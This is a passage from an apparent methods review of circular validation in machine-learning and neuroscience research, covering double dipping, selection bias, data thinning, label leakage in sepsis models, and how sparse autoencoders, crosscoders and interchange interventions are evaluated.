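The final loss predicted this outcome well, with a rank correlation (which compares only orderings) of −0.93. The loss a quarter of the way through training predicted it weakly, at −0.42. Directional conflict metrics measured at about the same early point failed to predict it; the strongest of the main metrics had a correlation of −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.08.

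At the end of training, three conflict metrics had correlations with the outcome of between 0.32 and 0.37 in absolute value. For all three, more conflict went with better results. The paper calls their signs inconsistent, but the only negative correlation is for the cosine, which falls as conflict rises. The choice of models may explain these correlations. Two of the three worst-performing methods also had the two lowest conflict rates, and among runs that had mastered drawing, no directional metric had a correlation above 0.23 in absolute value.

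Jiang, Luo and colleagues also intervened by removing the conflict between the gradients during training. Complete removal changed the outcome by 0.002, far less than the spread of 0.037 between seeds. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but the average conflict beforehand was only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little to remove.

Two other diagnostics show how much a few failed runs can change a correlation. The ratio of the two gradients' sizes correlated with the outcome at −0.65 across all checkpoints but at +0.02 among runs that had mastered drawing, so the ratio mainly reflected whether a run had learned to draw. Self-consistency, the share of questions about its own drawings that a network answers correctly, correlated with the outcome at −0.12 across all checkpoints and at +0.85 among runs that had mastered drawing. Some networks had collapsed into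 drawing blank scenes and answered questions about them correctly, and their high self-consistency had hidden the relation in the other networks.

The audit's figures also show how far a diagnostic's correlation with the loss determines its correlation with an outcome. If the diagnostic correlates with the loss at r, and the loss correlates with the outcome at s, the diagnostic's correlation with the outcome must lie within √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) of rs. Suppose r is 0.95. If the loss predicts the outcome as well as the final loss did here, the diagnostic's correlation with the outcome must be at least 0.76 in magnitude. If the loss predicts it only as well as the early loss did, that correlation could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.69. In both cases, any trust in the diagnostic must rest on evidence from the outcome.

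The grid world is also a favourable setting for the loss, because its held-out examples come from the same generator as the training data and test the same two tasks. Among the contest networks that Martin and Mahoney studied, higher training accuracy often went with lower test accuracy. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria for choosing a checkpoint on 26 tabular and two image datasets, and found that neither validation loss nor the target metric was always the best choice. The ranking also changed when the criterion was used to stop training, which determined which checkpoints were available.

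### Remedies and their limits

Differencing, which means correlating changes instead of levels, is easy and removes a steady drift. It can also remove a real relation. If the target property and a good diagnostic both rise along straight lines, their changes are constant apart from measurement noise, so the correlation between those changes will be near zero. Differencing also doubles the variance of independent measurement errors, and it doesn't remove the effects of sudden events that influence many quantities at once. For example, the learning rate in Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues' networks dropped tenfold after 60,000 steps and again after 90,000, and a drop like that can make many unrelated quantities jump together.

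A milder alternative is to subtract the part of each quantity that the step number predicts and correlate what remains. In the five-checkpoint example, this gives a correlation of +0.13. In the gradient audit, it reduced the gradient-size ratio's correlation from −0.65 to −0.53, so training time accounted for only a little of that correlation. The failed runs accounted for nearly all of it.

Comparing models at the same loss tests whether the diagnostic still predicts the outcome when loss can't explain it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because networks that learned faster had a lower loss after a fixed number of passes through the data, and that loss alone could predict the generalization gap. The match was imperfect because they estimated the loss from samples of the data, and the small remaining differences still correlated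 with the gap (τ = 0.149).

Matching on loss also restricts which models a study can include. These experiments left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) because many networks trained that way never reached a loss of 0.01. Training time can also still vary when the loss is fixed. The number of steps a network needed to reach a loss of 0.1 had a τ of −0.264 with the gap, so a study that matches on loss should report how well the step count alone predicts its outcome.

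Correlating within groups controls for common causes that a researcher has recorded, such as depth, but not for unrecorded ones. The groups are often tiny, and with three models in a group and no ties, τ can only be −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1, so the average is noisy unless there are many groups. Pooling the groups can also hide a good diagnostic. When Johnson and Zhang trained at constant learning rates without averaging the parameters over recent steps, their measure predicted the gap only among runs that shared a learning rate.

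The way runs are grouped can also change a correlation. The gradient audit separated runs by whether they had mastered drawing, but drawing accuracy is half of the outcome. Selecting on part of the outcome narrows its range and can weaken a real correlation. This may be part of why the gradient-size ratio's correlation fell to zero, but it cannot fully explain the drop, because self-consistency became a much stronger predictor in the same subset.

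Training from several independent seeds gives a more accurate count of the evidence. When Jiang, Luo and colleagues resampled their data to compute intervals, they kept all the checkpoints of a run together to avoid treating 252 checkpoints as 252 independent experiments. Their power calculation was less careful. They state that the study could reliably detect correlations of 0.36 with 63 runs and 0.18 with 252 checkpoints, but the second figure holds only if the checkpoints are independent.

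Adding seeds narrows the error bars but does not remove a trend that all the runs share. If twenty runs have similar loss curves, the step number will correlate with the loss in all twenty.

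## What held-out data does and does not fix

When readers doubt a result, researchers usually repeat the measurement on held-out data. This removes false agreement caused by random noise that affects both the choice of what to test and the test itself. It does little about false agreement caused by an algebraic relationship between the quantities being compared, or by trends they share.

### Double dipping

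Brain imaging is especially prone to the noise problem because a scan measures activity in about 100,000 small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and researchers often report on only a few of them. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against double dipping, which means using the same data to select voxels and then to test them.

Suppose 1,000 voxels do not respond to pictures of faces, so each measured response is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 23 of them will exceed 2 by chance. A researcher who keeps only those 23 will find an average response of about 2.4, which is 11 standard errors above zero. If the researcher scans again and averages the same 23 voxels, the new noise is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average will be close to 0.

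Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that splitting the data after selecting features doesn't prevent circularity. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scanning runs, the team selected the voxels in one brain region that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified both the type of object and the type of judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

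The classifier did equally well when the team replaced the scans with random numbers. The team had selected noise voxels whose odd and even runs happened to agree, so the even runs were no longer an independent test. Once the team selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the type of judgement, but only to about 75% for the type of object. The scans therefore contained information about the objects, though less than the first analysis suggested.

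Selection can distort results even in a truly active region. Researchers simulated 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels where A exceeded D, with a strict correction for the number of tests, and then tested in the same data whether A exceeded B. A sound test at the 5% level would find a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but this one found it in 20. Some voxels at the edge of the region were selected because noise had raised their response to A.

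The team also checked all 134 brain-imaging papers of this type that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The team did not think all 57 had false main claims, since some claims did not rest on the affected analysis. They could not measure how large the distortions were.

For a selective analysis to be valid, they require the test result to be statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Choosing a brain region by its anatomy meets this requirement. Choosing voxels with a high average response to conditions A and B, then testing the difference between A and B, may not. If the experiment has more data for A, the average for B is noisier, so the selection favours voxels with positive noise in B and biases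 the difference against A.

### The best layer and the best settings

To find where a network stores some information, a researcher may train a classifier on each layer and report the best test accuracy. Suppose there are 32 layers, none of which holds the information, and 200 test examples. Each accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, and the best of the 32 will average about 57%. With 10,000 uninformative neurons instead of 32 layers, the best will average about 64%. These figures assume independent errors, and the inflation is smaller when classifiers on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes.

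*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulated this "winner's curse". When no candidate had any effect, a standard 90% confidence interval for the winner's effect contained the true value in fewer than 1% of datasets. With a strong effect, the figure was 89%, because the truly best candidate nearly always won.

Widening the intervals to allow for the number of candidates helps, but they are still less reliable when the wrong candidate wins. In a simulation with a single real effect, they contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall but only 81% of the time in those cases.

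Splitting data into subgroups can have the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active. Or suppose a language model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random. It will get about 50 wrong on the first run and about 25 of those right on the second. If researchers report only the questions it missed on the first run, accuracy will rise from 0% to about 50%, although the model has not changed.

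Tuning a model's settings is also a form of selection. In tenfold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test. Some researchers first tune the settings on all the data, including the parts later used for testing. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared this practice with tuning separately in each round. Tuning beforehand gave a lower measured error rate on all 13 of their benchmark datasets, for example 26.3% instead of 27.5% on breast cancer and 3.7% instead of 4.3% on thyroid disease. Many of these gaps were about as large as the differences between competing algorithms, even though only two settings were tuned.

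Tuning more settings increases the risk of this kind of overfitting. When Cawley and Talbot gave each input its own scaling setting, the error score used for tuning on a heart dataset fell from 42.6 to 37.0, while the error rate on test data rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

Cawley and Talbot also found a bias that fresh data did not remove. Researchers often tuned a model on five versions of a dataset and used the median settings for all the others. This shortcut gave error rates that were too low even when Cawley and Talbot generated separate data for every step. The median of five sets of settings varies less than a single set, so the test measured a better-tuned model than a user with one dataset would get.

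### Splitting and thinning the data

The standard way to avoid double dipping is to select on one part of the data and test on another. A researcher can choose the best layer on 200 examples and report its accuracy on 200 others, or, in cross-validation, choose the layer again in each round without looking at that round's test examples. Splitting the data leaves less for each step. The test also becomes less independent each time the researcher sees the result, changes the choice and tests again on the same examples.

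Splitting the data does not work for some questions. Biologists often group cells by the activity of their genes and then ask which genes differ between the groups. If they form the groups using half of the cells, the other half have no group labels. They could assign each of these cells to the nearest group, but that uses the same gene activity they want to test. Suppose a gene's readings are pure noise and the assignment depends only on whether a cell's reading for that gene is above average. The two groups will then differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on that gene, however many more cells they collect.

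Data thinning avoids this by splitting each observation instead of the set of observations. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, describe how to do this for several kinds of data. If a gene has a count of ten molecules in a cell, for example, a researcher can toss a coin to assign each molecule to pile one or pile two. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, the two piles are independent. The researcher can then group the cells using pile one and test the genes using pile two, and every cell has both piles.

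For a reading x with bell-shaped noise of variance v, the recipe is to draw a random number e and use x/2 + e and x/2 − e. The covariance of these two halves is

v/4 − variance of e

so they are independent if e has variance v/4. The researcher therefore has to know v.

With clustered data, the variance v used for thinning has to be the variance within each true cluster, which nobody can calculate without already knowing the clusters. In *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when researchers use the overall variance instead. For example, two equally large clusters centred on −2 and +2, each with a variance of 1, have an overall variance of 5. Thinning with v = 5 adds too much noise, which makes the two halves of the data correlate at −0.67 within each cluster. If clustering on one half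 mistakenly splits a true cluster, the two pieces will therefore also differ in the half kept for testing. In simulations of this case, Hivert and colleagues found too many false positives.

Thinning can still be better than reusing the data. In their review, Neufeld and colleagues tried it on 1,000 blood cells of a single type, where few genes, if any, should differ between groups. The p-values were closer to correct than with double dipping, but still somewhat too small. Thinning also changes the question slightly. As *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) points out, it tests clusters found in a noisy copy of the data, which may not be the clusters in the original.

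Researchers who cluster a network's internal activations face the same difficulty, and they usually have no noise distribution to justify thinning. It would probably be easier to test the clusters against something outside the activations, such as human labels for the inputs.

### New examples with the same criterion

The new cells in the clustering example were independent of the old ones, so the grouping and the test shared no sampling noise. But the gene's reading both determined a cell's group and was the outcome of the test, and new examples cannot remove this kind of dependence.

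To see why, write a diagnostic as C + e and its validator as C + e′, where C is something the training objective puts into both, and e and e′ are sampling noise unrelated to C. Then

covariance = variance of C + covariance of e and e′

Measuring the two on separate examples makes the last term zero and leaves the variance of C unchanged. If C has a variance of 1 and each noise term has a variance of 0.25, the correlation on separate examples is 1/1.25, or 0.80. A larger held-out set makes circular agreement look stronger. With four times as many examples, the noise variance falls to about 0.06 and the correlation rises to 0.94.

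The identity σ² = L also holds when a researcher fits σ on held-out examples, and a sparse autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct activations will usually reconstruct new ones too. Success on held-out data is good evidence that these results generalise, but not that σ measures difficulty or that the autoencoder has found the network's true features.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues' condition still applies here, provided the null hypothesis is that the diagnostic does not measure the target property. Under that hypothesis σ² would still equal the loss, so the loss fails the condition as a validator no matter how the researcher splits the data, and the researcher needs a different one. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge, and warns that both can be hard to notice.

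### Labels computed from the inputs

Testing on held-out data also does not reveal the circularity in models like the sepsis predictors described earlier, because the formula these models relearn produced the test labels too. Riezler and Hagmann therefore argue that accurate prediction across test sets is not enough to show that a model is valid.

Hagmann and colleagues used records of 620 intensive-care patients to train a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 measurements. The score depends only on bilirubin, which was one of the 43. The network was right on 99.7% of the training records and 97% of about 80,000 test records, so held-out accuracy alone would not have alerted a researcher to the circularity.

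The team then replaced bilirubin with its average value in every test record. The network now predicted a score of 0 for 99.7% of the records, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of patients whose score was 0. A network trained without bilirubin reached 76%, no more accurate than always predicting 0, although its predictions did vary with the other measurements. Nearly all of the original network's 21-point advantage over always predicting 0 came from bilirubin, the measurement that defines the score.

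In another case, the shortcut stopped a network from using other useful information. Hagmann and Riezler studied a patent-search task in which citations between patents defined which ones were relevant. A network with citations among its inputs got a perfect F1 score (which combines the share of relevant patents it finds with the share of its finds that are relevant) on 500 held-out queries. When they blanked out the citations in the test data, its score fell to 0%. A network trained without citations scored 75.9% by using the similarity of the texts instead.

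This set-up is common in sepsis research. Hagmann and colleagues cite a review in which 21 of the 22 machine-learning studies created their labels with rules such as the consensus definition of sepsis. They report that the approaches described in the review also took as inputs the measurements used to define sepsis. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) had already objected to this set-up in several systems.

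Hagmann and colleagues offer a test that needs only a model's inputs and predictions. It uses a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and is therefore easy to inspect:

1. Find the simplest such model that reproduces the predictions almost perfectly.
2. Add the other inputs and check whether their curves become flat.

For the liver network, bilirubin alone accounted for 99% of the variation in the predictions, and the curves for the other inputs became flat. An input that is only a strong predictor would not normally flatten the other curves.

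The test can miss part of a definition if the data make that part redundant. When the team applied it to the sepsis labels, the test flagged suspected infection but not the organ score, although the definition requires both. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had an organ score below the threshold, so infection alone could reproduce nearly all the labels.

Doctors may legitimately diagnose a disease by applying its consensus definition to the defining measurements, though a short program with the thresholds would do this better than the network. Using those measurements in a model becomes a problem when researchers claim that the model has found new warning signs, or expect it to work for patients whose bilirubin nobody has measured.

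For those purposes, Hagmann and colleagues recommend keeping the labelling process separate from the inputs. Alternatively, researchers can have a model forecast the measurements, then apply the label's definition to the forecast. Predicting a future label directly may not be safe, because a patient's bilirubin today is often close to tomorrow's. If a dataset fills in tomorrow's missing reading with today's value, the "future" label comes from a number that was already in the model's input.

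## Sparse autoencoders judged by how well they reconstruct

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. The model can fit more features than the space has dimensions because only a few are active at once.

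An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. The decoder holds one direction for each latent and adds these up, in proportion to the latents, to give a reconstruction x̂. The standard training objective is

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average sum of the latents

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength λ the researcher sets. Some designs enforce sparsity directly instead. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch of inputs.

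Researchers usually report reconstruction as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (variance of x)

The variance of the activations doesn't depend on the SAE, so explained variance is the first term of the loss on a different scale. If the variance is 200, a reconstruction error of 60 gives an explained variance of 0.70 and an error of 30 gives 0.85. Across SAEs tested on the same activations, the correlation between explained variance and reconstruction error is exactly −1.

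### From low error to true features

A high explained variance shows that training worked. Many researchers also infer from it that the SAE has found the model's true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that this inference rests on the idea that, with only a few latents active, any misaligned direction should badly damage the reconstruction.

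Judging a sparse autoencoder by reconstruction clearly fails in some cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, because a single latent for the pair can reconstruct the data as well as two.

An SAE can also learn a wrong direction when features merely tend to occur together. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions, each has strength 1 when active, and an SAE may use only one latent at a time. Half the inputs contain both features, a quarter contain only the first and a quarter only the second. An SAE with the two true directions misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. If the diagonal between the two replaces the second direction, the error is 0.5 when only the second feature is present and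 zero otherwise. The average falls to 0.125, so training to reduce error will lead to the diagonal instead of the true direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in a toy model with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. When each input could activate only 5 latents, a trained SAE that mixed features together had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. With 11 active latents, the trained SAE learned the true features exactly. They also proved that when an SAE has too few active latents, the true features are not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them even if it starts there. Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real language model, but they argue that most SAEs in common use have too few.

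### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem in their synthetic test by giving every SAE the right settings. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations with about 20 features active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

When every feature was equally likely to be active, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves training less room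 to find alternative solutions.

Some features in real models are far more common than others, so in a second setting the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Feature frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct well but recover features poorly. In this setting, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that omits the rarer half of the features therefore loses almost no explained variance. A researcher who cares about a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous request, could easily miss it.

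A larger test showed an even clearer conflict between reconstruction and feature recovery. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and a hierarchy in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to fit what remains unexplained, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. When the features overlapped more, they explained more variance but recovered features less well. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each activation from only the first part of their list of latents, recovered features best despite poor reconstruction.

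Reconstruction does sometimes track feature recovery, however. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on the same benchmark at two sparsity levels. Across the eight results they report, explained variance and feature recovery have a rank correlation of 0.98. Matryoshka came last on both measures at the stricter sparsity level, although it had done well at recovery in the earlier results. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, which may explain the difference. Explained variance can therefore rank one collection of SAEs correctly and another backwards, and researchers need the true features to know which has happened. High explained variance also doesn't guarantee good recovery. One Matryoshka SAE in these runs explained 84% of the variance, yet the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was only 0.375.

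### Partly random SAEs

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared trained SAEs with three null baselines, each of which restricts part of the SAE to random values:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
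- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs each latent responds to. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.

The SAEs were scored on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing as well as reconstruction. For interpretability, one language model wrote a description of a latent from texts that activated it, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. Sparse probing measured how well the single most useful latent predicted a concept such as the language or sentiment of a text. Causal editing replaced some latents for one city with those for another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

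These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did as well on both, and picking the best of three for each metric favours the baselines, just as picking the best layer favours a classifier. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and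 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two were equal, because each SAE had only three training runs. The evidence supports the weaker claim that much of a trained SAE's score on these metrics can be reached without freely learned directions.

One objection is that the baselines still learn a lot. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by up to 37 degrees. It can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could align exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent doesn't need exact alignment to be useful. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to 0.31.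 Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The baselines therefore don't need large turns to score fairly well, though even a similarity of 0.31 is far above chance.

The encoder is a bigger problem for the comparison because it trains freely in both decoder baselines and alone determines when a latent is active. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that each latent had another latent's direction. Probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because neither metric uses the decoder. The causal-editing score, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

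A random decoder is therefore a weak null baseline for probing and interpretability, and a random encoder is a better one. With a frozen random encoder, the probing score was 0.08 below the trained SAE's, and only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Chanin randomised a whole SAE and matched its number of active latents to the original. This random SAE scored 0.744 on probing and 0.694 on interpretability. Training clearly improves both scores, but the random SAE still achieved about two-thirds of the trained one's advantage over guessing on probing (where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5). One reason is that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

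The frozen decoder's reconstruction also depends heavily on this choice among many latents. In 2,304 dimensions, a fixed set of 160 random directions would capture about 7% of an activation on average. When a trained encoder selected from 73,728 evenly drawn random directions, the SAE explained 43% of the variance. Drawing the directions to match the overall spread of the activations raised this to the 57% in the table.

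### The SAEBench audit

Chanin tested the metrics themselves, using SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations. The audit asked three questions of them:

1. Does a metric give the same score when researchers rerun it on the same SAE with a new random seed?
2. Does it agree with the recovery of known features in synthetic data?
3. Does it distinguish between different SAEs during training by more than its own fluctuations?

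Two metrics, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. It switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. TPP switches off the latents most important for recognising one profession and measures whether other professions can still be recognised. With 500 latents switched off, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained. At the standard setting of 10 latents, the SCR score still got worse for two of the four SAEs.

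Chanin treats these declines as evidence against the metrics. This assumes that training improves an SAE, which is partly in dispute, since training might lower the reconstruction error while making the features worse. The synthetic test avoids this assumption and provides strong evidence against SCR. At its standard setting, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR's rank correlation with the recovery of true directions was −0.64. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its standard setting and +0.60 with 500 latents, so its decline during training is harder to interpret.

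The most reliable feature-quality metric was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its classifiers by cross-validation. Its scores varied by about 0.2% between reruns. In the synthetic test, scores from ordinary sparse probing with 16 latents had correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 with the recovery of true directions, on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. But even sae-probes was poor at distinguishing four close variants of one design. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best with each of three training seeds.

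Reconstruction error separated SAEs more cleanly than any of the feature-quality metrics. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread in scores across four quite different SAEs by the fluctuation in scores from checkpoint to checkpoint. This signal-to-noise ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

Training minimises reconstruction error directly, so the error should be expected to change smoothly and improve steadily. This does not make it the best measure of whether an SAE has found true features. Two of the four SAEs could use 100 active latents instead of 50, which lowers the error by design. Counting active latents would separate these two from the others very precisely, but it would not show whether any latent matched a feature. The Matching Pursuit results show that reconstruction error can be precise without being valid,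 since the wrong SAE scored better on it.

### Interpretability scores on random transformers

Automated interpretability looks like a more independent validator, because the SAE's loss has no term for whether anyone can describe a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features consistently beat its baselines on automated interpretability scores, even when it tested the descriptions on randomly chosen text rather than on the text that most activated each feature.

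These scores depend heavily on how researchers produce them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For one type of score on a small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten or twenty best latents on one draw often overlapped with the best on another no more than they would by chance. The study did not test whether the scores measure interpretability.

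In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what a good score implies about the underlying network. They replaced the trained parameters of Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on both the original and the random networks. As a control, they fed the trained networks fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same token never had the same input twice.

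In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two kinds of network. The gap in interpretability was wider in smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks found that the scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

A plausible explanation is that language is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and random layers preserve much of this structure. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single word, which is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as it should if later latents represent more abstract concepts. In random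 networks, it was generally lower and did not show this increase. The token measure therefore showed a difference between trained and random networks that the scores had not. However, a wide spread is not itself a sign of quality, because the noise control had one too.

In fuzzing, the main score in this experiment, a language model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text are the ones that activate a latent. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable for individual latents under every change they tried. Noise in the score could hide a real difference between trained and random networks, although it did not hide the difference from the control. Heap and colleagues argue only that high average scores can't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones, which leaves open whether they do.

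### Decoder norms in crosscoders

A sparsity penalty can also create a pattern that looks like a discovery. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each latent has a single activation value but a separate decoder direction for each model. If a latent's decoder direction for the base model has a norm of zero, researchers may conclude that the concept is unique to the chat model.

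Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed why this can be wrong. The standard crosscoder's penalty is the latent's activity multiplied by the sum of the two norms. Suppose a latent has activity 1 when it is on, and its concept is present in one model's activations with strength c. If the decoder uses a norm of n for that model, the model's share of the loss is

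(c − n)² + λn

This is smallest at n = c − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. If λ is 0.5 and the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the norms are 0.75 and 0. The latent then appears to be unique to the chat model, although the base model contains the concept at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

In latent decoupling, a crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. The penalty is the same as for one shared latent because the norms add up to the same total. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the separate ones look like concepts unique to each model.

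To detect both problems, they calculated the multiple of each supposedly chat-only latent's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations. This fit has no sparsity penalty that could push the multiple to zero. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 latents in Gemma-2-2B classified as chat-only by their norms failed this check.

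Minder and colleagues also tested the latents against the chat model's behaviour, which the crosscoder's training objective does not include. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how close its next-token predictions came to the chat model's own. With the standard crosscoder, the half of the latents ranked as most chat-specific by their norms brought the predictions no closer than the other half did. Ranking the latents by the penalty-free fit instead identified the more important ones.

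The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents without penalising norms directly. The norms were informative in this crosscoder. Over the first nine tokens tested, the top half of the latents closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the bottom half closed 6%. Whether the measurement is useful or misleading can therefore depend on the training objective.

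Even in this improved version, good reconstruction was an incomplete guide to behaviour. Over full responses, adding all of the latents closed 59% of the gap, but adding the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish chat-specific latents for concepts that the model learned during chat training from those for old concepts that it now uses in new situations.

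## Causal maps and circuits fitted to the score that certifies them

To find out which algorithm a network follows, researchers often change its internal states and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This is usually better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the internal state affects the output. The evidence is weaker when researchers try many candidate explanations, keep the one that scores highest on the intervention test, and then cite that score as evidence that the explanation is true. A flexible enough search can find a high-scoring explanation even for a network that has learned nothing.

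### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the values produced by another input, the source. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if its two inputs, p and q, are both 1. The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. The network has two hidden neurons, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

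h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

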